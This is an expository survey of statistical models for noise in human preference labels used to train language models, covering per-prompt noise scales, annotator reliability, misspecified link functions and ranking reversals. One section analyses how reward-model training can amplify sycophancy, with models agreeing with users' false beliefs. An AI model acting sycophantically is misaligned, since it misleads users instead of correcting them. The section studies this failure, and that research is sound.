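The noise in Danish passengers' choices grew with the cost of the trip, and in lottery experiments the noise varied with the pair of lotteries. Annotators' noise could easily vary with what they are comparing, too. Fifty extra words are easy to notice in a one-paragraph reply but not in a long report, and two proofs are harder to compare than two greetings. The economists had measured costs and prizes, but annotation researchers have to infer the noise from features of the text.

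Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt its own noise scale q(x). If r is the reward, the chance that an annotator prefers the first response is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/q(x)}}$$

They combine this with the strength of each preference, which the method turns into a margin m of 1, 2 or 3, multiplied by a constant. If Δ is the language model's reward gap in favour of the response the annotator preferred, the most successful version of the method trains on the score

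$$\frac{\Delta - m}{q(x)}$$

Training raises this score, most strongly when the gap is smaller than the margin. A large q makes training less sensitive to departures from the margin. The best-performing version also adjusts each response's reward for its length.

To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues first train five preliminary language models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each model to calculate reward gaps for the remaining fifth. They then train a small neural network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. The network tends to give a larger scale to the kinds of prompts where the gaps fall short of the margins.

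The next table shows how often the trained language models beat ordinary DPO on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, with the Skywork reward model as the judge.

| Language model | Rewards adjusted for length | Win rate, constant scale | Win rate, learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | No | 50.6% | 55.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 56.6% | 65.3% |

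The learned scale helps in all three cases, but by very different amounts. For the larger model, it adds one point without the length adjustment, which is well within the margin of error. With the adjustment, it adds almost nine, and the learned-scale model wins 57.7% of direct comparisons with the constant-scale one. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation could be chance.

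On HelpSteer2, the length-adjusted version of the smaller model beat DPO on 64.7% of 224 prompts. SimPO, an existing method that also adjusts for length but doesn't learn a noise scale, beat DPO on 63.0%. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

These results show that the method can improve responses according to a reward model, but not that annotators are noisier on prompts with larger scales. Showing that would require the learned scale to predict how often people disagree or change their answers.

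Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison can't identify the scale, even if the margin and the score are known exactly. Suppose the margin is 1 and the score is 2. The gap could be 3 with a scale of 1, or 5 with a scale of 2, since (3 − 1)/1 and (5 − 1)/2 are both 2. More votes on the same pair don't help, because they reveal only the ratio (gap − margin)/scale.

Three responses can be enough because their gaps have to add up. Suppose all three margins are 1, and the scores are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2.5 for A over C. Each gap equals the scale times the score, plus the margin, so

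$$(q + 1) + (q + 1) = 2.5q + 1$$

The only solution is a scale of 2. If the margin for A over C had been 2 instead, the margins would have added up in the same way as the gaps. A different scale could then have left all three scores the same, so the scores wouldn't have identified the scale.

In practice, nobody observes the scores, and researchers create the margins by converting words into numbers. The data also rarely contain the comparisons the proof requires. In the HelpSteer3 training data, about 97% of prompts have only one pair of responses, and only 12 prompts meet the proof's condition. No prompts in HelpSteer2 meet it. The method therefore relies on similar prompts having similar scales.

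Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted scale may reflect unclear requests or difficult tasks, but may also reflect mistakes by the preliminary models, so it isn't necessarily annotation noise. They show that without the length adjustment, a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger scale even if nothing else differs. They also give an example in which two prompts with identical data get different scales, so variation in the fitted scale isn't evidence of unequal noise.

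### A reliability score for each annotator

Many researchers give each annotator a reliability parameter, which is the inverse of a noise scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several such models, including some in which reliability depends on the type of task or the annotator's characteristics.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict reliability from an annotator's characteristics z, such as age and education:

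$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(z)\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

This model is adapted from one that Fiebig and colleagues fitted to choices about pizzas and medical tests. In the model, the reward function r is the same for everyone, so people differ only in how closely their choices follow it.

They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses. The table shows some of the estimated differences in reliability between other groups and a baseline group.

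| Characteristic | Difference in reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they had used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

The intervals are probably too narrow. They treat all the pairs as independent, but someone who scores four responses produces six pairs from only four scores, and each person scored responses to several prompts.

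More fundamentally, the model can't tell an unreliable annotator from one with unusual tastes. Suppose half of all pairs differ only in accuracy and half only in length, and most people prefer the more accurate answer and the longer one. An annotator who always prefers the more accurate answer and the shorter one would agree with the majority on half the pairs. The model would give this annotator a reliability of about zero, the same as someone who tosses a coin, even though the annotator is perfectly consistent.

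Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people contradicted themselves when rating the harmfulness of similar prompts, and found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation. Age may therefore predict how closely someone's tastes match the average better than it predicts their consistency. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different tasks.

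People who contradicted themselves less often rated the prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. But someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could explain at least part of the pattern.

Arena ratings can be used to test whether reliability scores improve predictions. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used public votes on Chatbot Arena to estimate a score for each language model and a reliability score for each voter. They kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of the original 33,000 votes.

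| Model | Mean squared prediction error | Chance of ranking a win above a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same reliability for everyone | 0.1234 | 75.0% |
| Reliability differs between voters | 0.1208 | 75.8% |

The improvement is small, and the reported uncertainty in each error is about 0.003. It could still be real, since testing both models on the same votes would make the difference between their errors more certain than either error alone. But it could also have a cause other than noise, because Arena voters write their own requests, and someone who asks easy questions will see less difference between strong and weak language models.

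Liu, Li and colleagues also changed some people's votes to test whether their method could find bad voters. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 90% or more. These voters were easier to find than truly careless ones. In the "random" version, a vote for model A always became a tie or a vote for model B, whereas a careless voter would often pick the better model by luck.

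Companies already sell this kind of analysis. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a Bradley–Terry model that estimates each rater's reliability and gives less weight to inconsistent raters. Two of the researchers, Till Aczel and Lucas Theis, worked for Mabyduck, a firm that offers such evaluations.

Collecting more pairwise comparisons won't necessarily separate noise from taste. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

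### Tasks and sessions

Economists gave different tasks to the same people or to randomly assigned groups, but annotation projects seldom do. When annotators agree more on one kind of request than another, as in HelpSteer3, the difference may therefore come from the annotators rather than the requests.

Some evidence suggests that the form of the task matters. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's harm ratings for pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. The technical wording may have hidden the danger, in which case the 0 was a misunderstanding, not a random error.

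Choosing between responses may also reveal more than scoring them separately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs that had equal helpfulness scores. This resembles Swait and Louviere's finding that choices were somewhat less noisy than ratings. However, the helpfulness scale has only five levels, so two responses can get the same score without being equally good.

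Learning and fatigue are still open questions. The surveys that economists used to study them gave mixed results and were much shorter than an annotator's working day. None of the annotation results above compare a person's early judgments with later ones. The repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came three days later, so they can't show how judgments change within a session.

A fair test of annotator fatigue would put the pairs in random order and compare the noise scale at the start and end of a shift. Without random order, harder pairs at the end could look like fatigue.

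### How well each finding carries over

| Finding | Condition that produced it | Evidence from annotators | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | Many choices per person, including some with an obvious best answer | Failed attention checks and some changed verdicts, but the rate is uncertain | Supported |
| Heavy tails beyond lapses | Large utility gaps, rare options and missing features | Choices follow the logistic curve in one reward model, which could hide a different shape | Untested |
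| Asymmetric curve for pairs | Labelled options with different curves or errors | Random order removes the labels, and position effects look small | Doubtful |
| Skewed errors on longer menus | Choices among three or more options | Some data sets have the right format | Untested |
| Noise that depends on the options | Measured costs or prizes that vary widely | A learned scale for each prompt improves training, but may not measure noise | Plausible |
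| Noise that differs between people | Many choices per person, and a way to separate noise from taste | Reliability scores slightly improve predictions of arena votes, but also reflect taste | Plausible |
| Noise that differs between tasks | Different tasks for the same people or random groups | Ratings change with the wording, though not always because of noise | Plausible |
| Learning or fatigue | Long series of choices in a known order | No comparison of early and late judgments in the studies above | Untested |

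## What goes wrong if the assumed noise is wrong?

The damage depends on which part of the assumption is wrong. A logit with the wrong error shape often still gives roughly the right relative weights and ranks the options correctly. Noise that differs between comparisons does more harm, because it can make the best option look second best. Pooling people who disagree and treating their disagreement as noise can also reverse a ranking.

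### A wrong shape can leave the ratios right

In 1983, Paul Ruud gave conditions under which a model with the wrong error distribution still finds the right ratios between utility weights. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood* (2025) sets them out for choices between two options. The errors must be independent of the features X, and the average of each feature must be a straight-line function of systematic utility:

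$$E(X \mid V) = aV + b$$

In large samples, the fitted weights then equal the true weights multiplied by a common factor, which cancels out of any ratio.

To see why, we can call the difference between the true choice probability and the logit's prediction the miss. Fitting a logit with a constant makes the misses average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature. We can multiply all the true weights by one factor, and choose that factor and the constant so that the misses average zero and are uncorrelated with V. These misses depend only on V, and the average of each feature given V is a straight line in V, so the misses are uncorrelated with every feature too. The logit's log-likelihood has a single peak, so the scaled weights and this constant must be its estimates.

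Features that follow a joint normal distribution meet the straight-line condition, but the few fixed levels that survey designers usually pick often don't. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) reports that Ruud admitted the assumption was "too restrictive to be generally applicable".

Suppose a survey offers pairs of trains in which one is always ten minutes faster and either $5 cheaper or $5 more expensive. Saving ten minutes is worth 2 units of utility and saving $5 is worth 1, so travellers would pay $10 to save ten minutes. The faster train's utility is higher by 3 units when it is cheaper and by 1 when it is more expensive. The table shows what a logit would estimate from the choice shares under each of three error distributions, which are scaled to give the same shares when the utility gap is 1.

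| True errors | Faster train chosen when cheaper | Faster train chosen when dearer | Estimated value of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 95.3% | 73.1% | $10.00 |
| Normal | 96.8% | 73.1% | $9.20 |
| Cauchy | 88.6% | 73.1% | $14.50 |

The logit estimate is slightly off when the errors are normal and far off when they are Cauchy. If the differences in time and cost had followed a joint normal distribution, the estimate would have been $10 in all three cases.

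Cramer simulated 100 datasets of 3,000 choices for each of several error distributions, then fitted a logit to each dataset. Two features each had a true weight of 1.

| True errors | Average estimated weight | Average effect of one unit on the choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.01 | 12.8 points |
| Normal | 0.96 | 12.6 points |
| t with six degrees of freedom | 1.03 | 13.0 points |
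| Only two possible values | 0.84 | 12.1 points |

The estimated effects barely change, even when the error can take only two values. But this was an easy test, because the features were normally distributed, which satisfies Ruud's condition. The t-distribution in the test also had six degrees of freedom, so its tails were much thinner than those implied by the London estimate of about two.

Real data give the same conclusion some support. In London data, assuming noise with heavier tails hardly changed the estimated value of time. In earlier work on bank loans, Cramer found that the data clearly contradicted the logit model, but the logit still classified new loans almost as well as a more suitable model.

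### Unequal noise is less forgiving

In 1985, Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches examined what happens when an analyst leaves out a relevant feature. If the feature is unrelated to the others, its contribution to utility joins the error and makes it larger. The remaining weights all shrink by the factor

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \beta_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2)/\sigma^2}}$$

where $X_2$ is the missing feature, $\beta_2$ is its weight and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original error. If the missing feature adds as much variance as the original error, the weights shrink to 71% of their size. When Cramer simulated this case, they shrank to 66%, because leaving out the feature also changed the error's shape. The average effect of the remaining feature stayed at 12.9 points. So an analyst shouldn't compare the size of weights from two surveys that measured different features, but the ratios within each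 survey can still be right.

This case is fairly harmless because the missing feature adds the same amount of noise to every choice. Yatchew and Griliches also showed that when noise differs between choices, estimates that assume equal noise generally don't approach the true weights, however large the sample. In ordinary linear regression, unequal noise only makes the usual measures of uncertainty wrong. Sarrias (2023) points out in *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* that unequal noise makes the estimates themselves wrong in a standard logit or probit.

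Assuming the wrong noise can cause large errors in the estimated weights. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, simulated choices with true weights of −2 and 1. In the case with the most unequal noise, where 1,000 people chose between two options, the logit's estimates centred on −0.86 and 0.63, so the ratio of their sizes fell from 2 to about 1.4. Intervals that should have contained the true weight in 80% of simulations almost never contained the first weight and contained the second in only 6%.

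Many researchers use "robust" standard errors to protect against such problems, but these made practically no difference in the simulation, because they change only the width of a confidence interval and here the interval was centred on the wrong value. However, Guggisberg proves that under mild conditions a logit still estimates the sign of each weight correctly.

The estimated order of particular options can still be wrong. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities of 3, 2 and 0. A is long and technical, so annotators find it hard to judge, and every comparison involving A has a noise scale of 4 instead of 1.

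| Comparison | True utility gap | Noise scale | First response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 4 | 56.2% |
| A against C | 3 | 4 | 67.9% |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 88.1% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair estimates that A leads C by 1.21 and B leads C by 1.32. It therefore ranks B first, although A is the best response and wins most of its comparisons against each of B and C.

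This happens because, with equal numbers of each comparison, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins about 132 times and A about 124. The model would have put A first if annotators had compared only A and B, so adding a poor response to the data reverses the order of the two good ones.

### Estimators that don't assume a curve

Horowitz and Savin (2001), in *Binary Response Models*, call it restrictive and unrealistic to assume that the analyst knows the link function's form. Econometricians have developed several ways to estimate utility weights without choosing that form in advance, but these methods still need some assumptions about the error.

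In 1975, Charles Manski introduced the maximum score method, which Horowitz used on the Washington commuters. It assumes only that the error has a median of zero whatever the features are. In the example above, the method would correctly put A first.

The drawback of maximum score is that its estimates are less precise. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that the uncertainty in the maximum score weights shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit.

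Stephen Cosslett's 1983 method estimates the weights and the curve together. It assumes the error has the same distribution for every choice, but that distribution can have any shape. For each candidate set of weights, the method sorts the choices by utility gap and finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Suppose gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce shares of 50%, 70%, 65% and 90% from equal numbers of choices. The 70% and 65% are in the wrong order, so the curve replaces both with their average, 67.5%. The method then selects the weights whose curve gives the highest log-likelihood.

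Roger Klein and Richard Spady's 1993 method estimates the share at each gap by averaging choices with similar gaps. The resulting curve is smooth and doesn't have to rise everywhere. In large samples, no method that avoids assuming the curve's shape can estimate the weights more precisely.

| Method | Shape of the error | Can the noise differ between choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Logistic | No |
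| Cosslett | Any | No |
| Klein and Spady | Any that gives a smooth curve | Only with the utility gap |
| Maximum score | Any with a median of zero | Yes |

Cosslett's method, which estimates the curve's shape from the data, would also wrongly put B first. If A were the best response and all comparisons shared one rising curve, A would beat C at least as often as B does. But A beats C 67.9% of the time and B beats C 88.1% of the time, so ranking A first fits the data badly. Ranking B slightly ahead of A fits both rates exactly and causes a smaller misfit elsewhere, because the curve gives A a 50% chance of beating B when the actual rate is 56.2%.

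### Training a language model without a known curve

Kallus adapts these methods to language models, under the name semiparametric preference optimization. Let $h(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where π is the best possible language model under the penalty for drifting from the original one. As in DPO, the difference between two rewards is β times the difference in h, so if F is the true link function,

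$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)]\big) = \Psi\big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big)$$

Since F is unknown, we can absorb β into a new unknown curve, Ψ. The prompt and the two responses then affect the choice only through one number, the difference in h. This is a single-index model, like the one Horowitz tested on the Washington commuters.

For example, suppose a language model becomes twice as likely to produce one response and half as likely to produce another. The index for this pair is ln 4, or 1.39. DPO with a β of 1 assumes that annotators pick the first response 80% of the time. A method that leaves the curve unknown instead estimates that rate from annotators' choices in comparisons with an index near 1.39.

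The argument requires that the language model being trained can represent the best policy. The choices also don't determine the overall scale of the rewards, so they can't be used to decide how far to move from the original model. Kallus therefore sets a limit on that distance and rescales the trained model to meet it.

There are three versions of the method:

- PSPO follows Cosslett. It alternates between fitting the best rising curve and adjusting the language model.
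- OSPO follows Klein and Spady. Small errors in the estimated curve hardly matter, because their effect on the result grows with the square of their size. Since the curve doesn't have to rise, the method can learn the reward upside down, so it finally checks the direction against the choices.
- RSPO doesn't estimate a curve. It compares pairs of comparisons, and aims to give a higher index to those in which annotators picked the first response than to those in which they picked the second.

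In practice, RSPO needs a smooth training objective, and Kallus uses a logistic one. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the indices of two comparisons, each measured in favour of the response the annotator picked, training minimises the sum of $\ln(1+e^{-s_i-s_j})$ over all pairs of comparisons. DPO applies the same function to each comparison separately. The smooth objective makes RSPO easier to train, but the guarantee that RSPO works for any curve no longer applies directly.

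### Tests on simulated choices

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices from the curve

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(d-s)}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(d+s)}}$$

where d is the reward gap and s controls the departure from the logistic curve. The next table gives the chance of choosing the better response at each end of the range tested.

| Reward gap | s = 0 (logistic) | s = 1.5 |
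|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.9% |

In the first experiment, Kallus trained a small neural network on 1,000 simulated pairs to choose among ten actions, and repeated this 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO and RSPO got worse as s increased, though RSPO tolerated small departures from the logistic curve. PSPO's results stayed roughly level, and OSPO's were the best throughout.

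The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, which wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A public reward model from the Skywork family supplied the "true" rewards, and the simulated choices again followed the curve above. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic, and the new methods were less affected. But OSPO and PSPO were unstable, and RSPO was the most dependable of the three, unlike in the first experiment. There were only four runs, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively.

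These choices were simulated, so the experiments show that a wrong curve can harm DPO, but not that human annotators' choices follow such a curve. The simulated departure from the assumed curve is also unlike those that seem most likely in people. With s at 1.5, choices are nearly random at small gaps and nearly certain at large ones, whereas heavy tails and lapses make choices at large gaps less certain. Annotators would produce the simulated curve if half of them favoured the first response by 1.5 units and the other half favoured the second by the same amount, but the position effects measured so far are much smaller.

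The method also assumes that the errors are independent of the prompt and the responses, so it allows for noise of unknown shape but not for heteroskedasticity, where the amount of noise varies with the prompt or responses. If proofs are noisier to compare than greetings, no single curve describes both, whether learned or logistic.

Maximum score estimation would allow the noise to vary, but Kallus doubts that it can identify the best policy for a flexible language model. The method uses only which response in each pair is better, and many different reward functions rank the responses the same way. Training on any of these functions would still be useful, but they would lead to different policies.

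### A fit with the opposite sign

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct a case in which Bradley–Terry gets the sign of an average reward gap wrong. The gap is between responses that agree with a user's false belief and responses that correct it. If the agreeing responses have the higher average reward, a small amount of training on that reward makes the model agree more often.

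In the example, responses a and b agree with the user's mistake, and c and d correct it. The original model produces a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. When one response agrees and the other corrects, annotators choose as follows.

| Comparison | Agreeing response chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a against d | 12.6% | −1.94 |
| b against c | 35.6% | −0.59 |
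| b against d | 98.0% | 3.89 |

The log-odds favour agreeing by an average of 0.316 when weighted by how often the model produces each response. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all six possible pairs gives agreeing responses an average reward that is 0.066 lower.

The fitted sign may not be wrong. With the same weights, annotators pick the agreeing response only 48.4% of the time. The positive average comes entirely from comparing b with d, where a choice rate close to 100% produces very large log-odds. Someone who cares about how often people prefer each kind of response would agree with the fitted sign.

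The example isn't about the shape of the noise either. Annotators choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94.4% and c over b 64.4%. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of utilities can fit them with any symmetric link. Even a mixture of people with different tastes couldn't produce these rates if each person ranked the responses consistently, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The rates could then add up to at most 200%, but they add up to 257%.

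Shapira and colleagues also prove when the sign must be right. Suppose the true and fitted probabilities for these mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones miss by ε on average. A positive average in the log-odds then guarantees a positive fitted gap if it exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the fit misses by two percentage points on average, the threshold is 0.22, the log-odds of a 55.5% choice rate. The guarantee doesn't apply to the counterexample because the fit misses by 40 points on b against d alone.

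### When disagreement looks like noise

Pooling people with different tastes is a more ordinary way that the sign of an average preference can be reversed. Suppose 70% of users prefer a joking reply to a plain one by 1.5 units, while the other 30% prefer the plain reply by 6. Everyone's choices follow a logit model with the same noise scale. Users then choose the joking reply 57% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.29 higher. But the plain reply is better by 0.75 units on average, because the people who prefer it care much more.

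The model treats the 43% who chose the plain reply as people who share the majority's mild taste but whose random errors outweighed it. More data would only make the estimate of 0.29 more precise.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how much this can reduce users' average utility. They assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, and divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a training method delivers. Without a limit on drift, the worst-case ratio for RLHF and DPO is at least roughly β, which here measures how consistently users choose. The worst-case ratio is about half that for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win comparisons against any rival model. With a limit on drift, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β or have no upper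 bound, depending on which pairs people compare.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much typical users lose. They also depend on comparing utilities between people. In the joke example, the 30% might care only as much as the others but choose with a quarter of the noise, which would produce the same choices. The joking reply would then be better on average, and the fitted model would have the right sign.

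Raheja and Pochhi noted that recovering the different tastes requires rankings of three or more responses. Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2025) show that this limit remains even with infinitely many people if each makes only a few pairwise choices. They also adapt DPO to sort annotators into types and train a language model for each type. They then combine these models into one, aiming to keep the largest loss to any type small.

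This gives developers a reason to collect rankings. But even when they know that 30% of users dislike the jokes, someone still has to decide how much weight to give that dislike when choosing one response for everyone.

### Is the right order enough?

Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They point out that both Bradley–Terry and an ordinary classifier can meet this weaker requirement, so developers don't need Bradley–Terry in particular.

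The argument works well for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The result depends only on how the rewards rank the responses, as the formula that Shapira and colleagues derive for this method confirms. A developer who uses the reward model only in this way can ignore the shape of the noise as long as the model ranks the responses correctly.

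Training with a drift penalty also uses the size of the gaps between rewards, because it multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and β is 1. Annotators choose the middle one over the worst 73.1% of the time and the best over the worst 88.6% of the time. If their errors are Cauchy, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. A logit fitted to these two comparisons estimates 0, 1 and 2.05.

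| Response | Probability with the true rewards | Probability with the logit's rewards | Logit's rewards, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| Middle | 11% | 24% | 13% |
| Best | 84% | 68% | 84% |

The order is right, but the trained model produces the best response too rarely. Weakening the penalty, as in the last column, removes most of the error, and developers tune the penalty anyway. But a single penalty can't correct the error on every prompt if the rewards are compressed on some and stretched on others.

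The shape of the noise matters more when a developer averages rewards over prompts. Suppose a new writing style beats the old one 73.1% of the time on 90% of prompts, but only 1% of the time on the other 10%. The next table shows the new style's average advantage under four link functions, again scaled to agree at a gap of 1.

| Assumed link | Reward gap on most prompts | Reward gap on the other prompts | Average gap |
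|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1 | −3.8 | 0.52 |
| Logit | 1 | −4.6 | 0.44 |
| Robit with two degrees of freedom | 1 | −9.5 | −0.05 |
| Cauchy | 1 | −35.8 | −2.7 |

All four models rank the styles the same way for each prompt, but they differ on which is better overall. The robit is close to the one estimated for London travellers, so the difference doesn't arise only under extreme assumptions. Lapses make the problem worse, because if annotators answer at random in 2% of choices, even an infinitely bad response would win 1% of the time, so the gap on the other prompts could be almost any size.

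A ranking alone is also not enough to recover an expert's beliefs, which is what Mikkola and colleagues aim to do. Those beliefs might be about which settings will work best when training a machine learning model. If the expert picks one setting over another 88.6% of the time, the logistic curve implies that the expert considers it about 8 times as likely to be the best, while the Cauchy curve implies about 20 times. Both curves rank the two settings correctly, but an automated search that relied on the larger number would spend far less time on the alternative.
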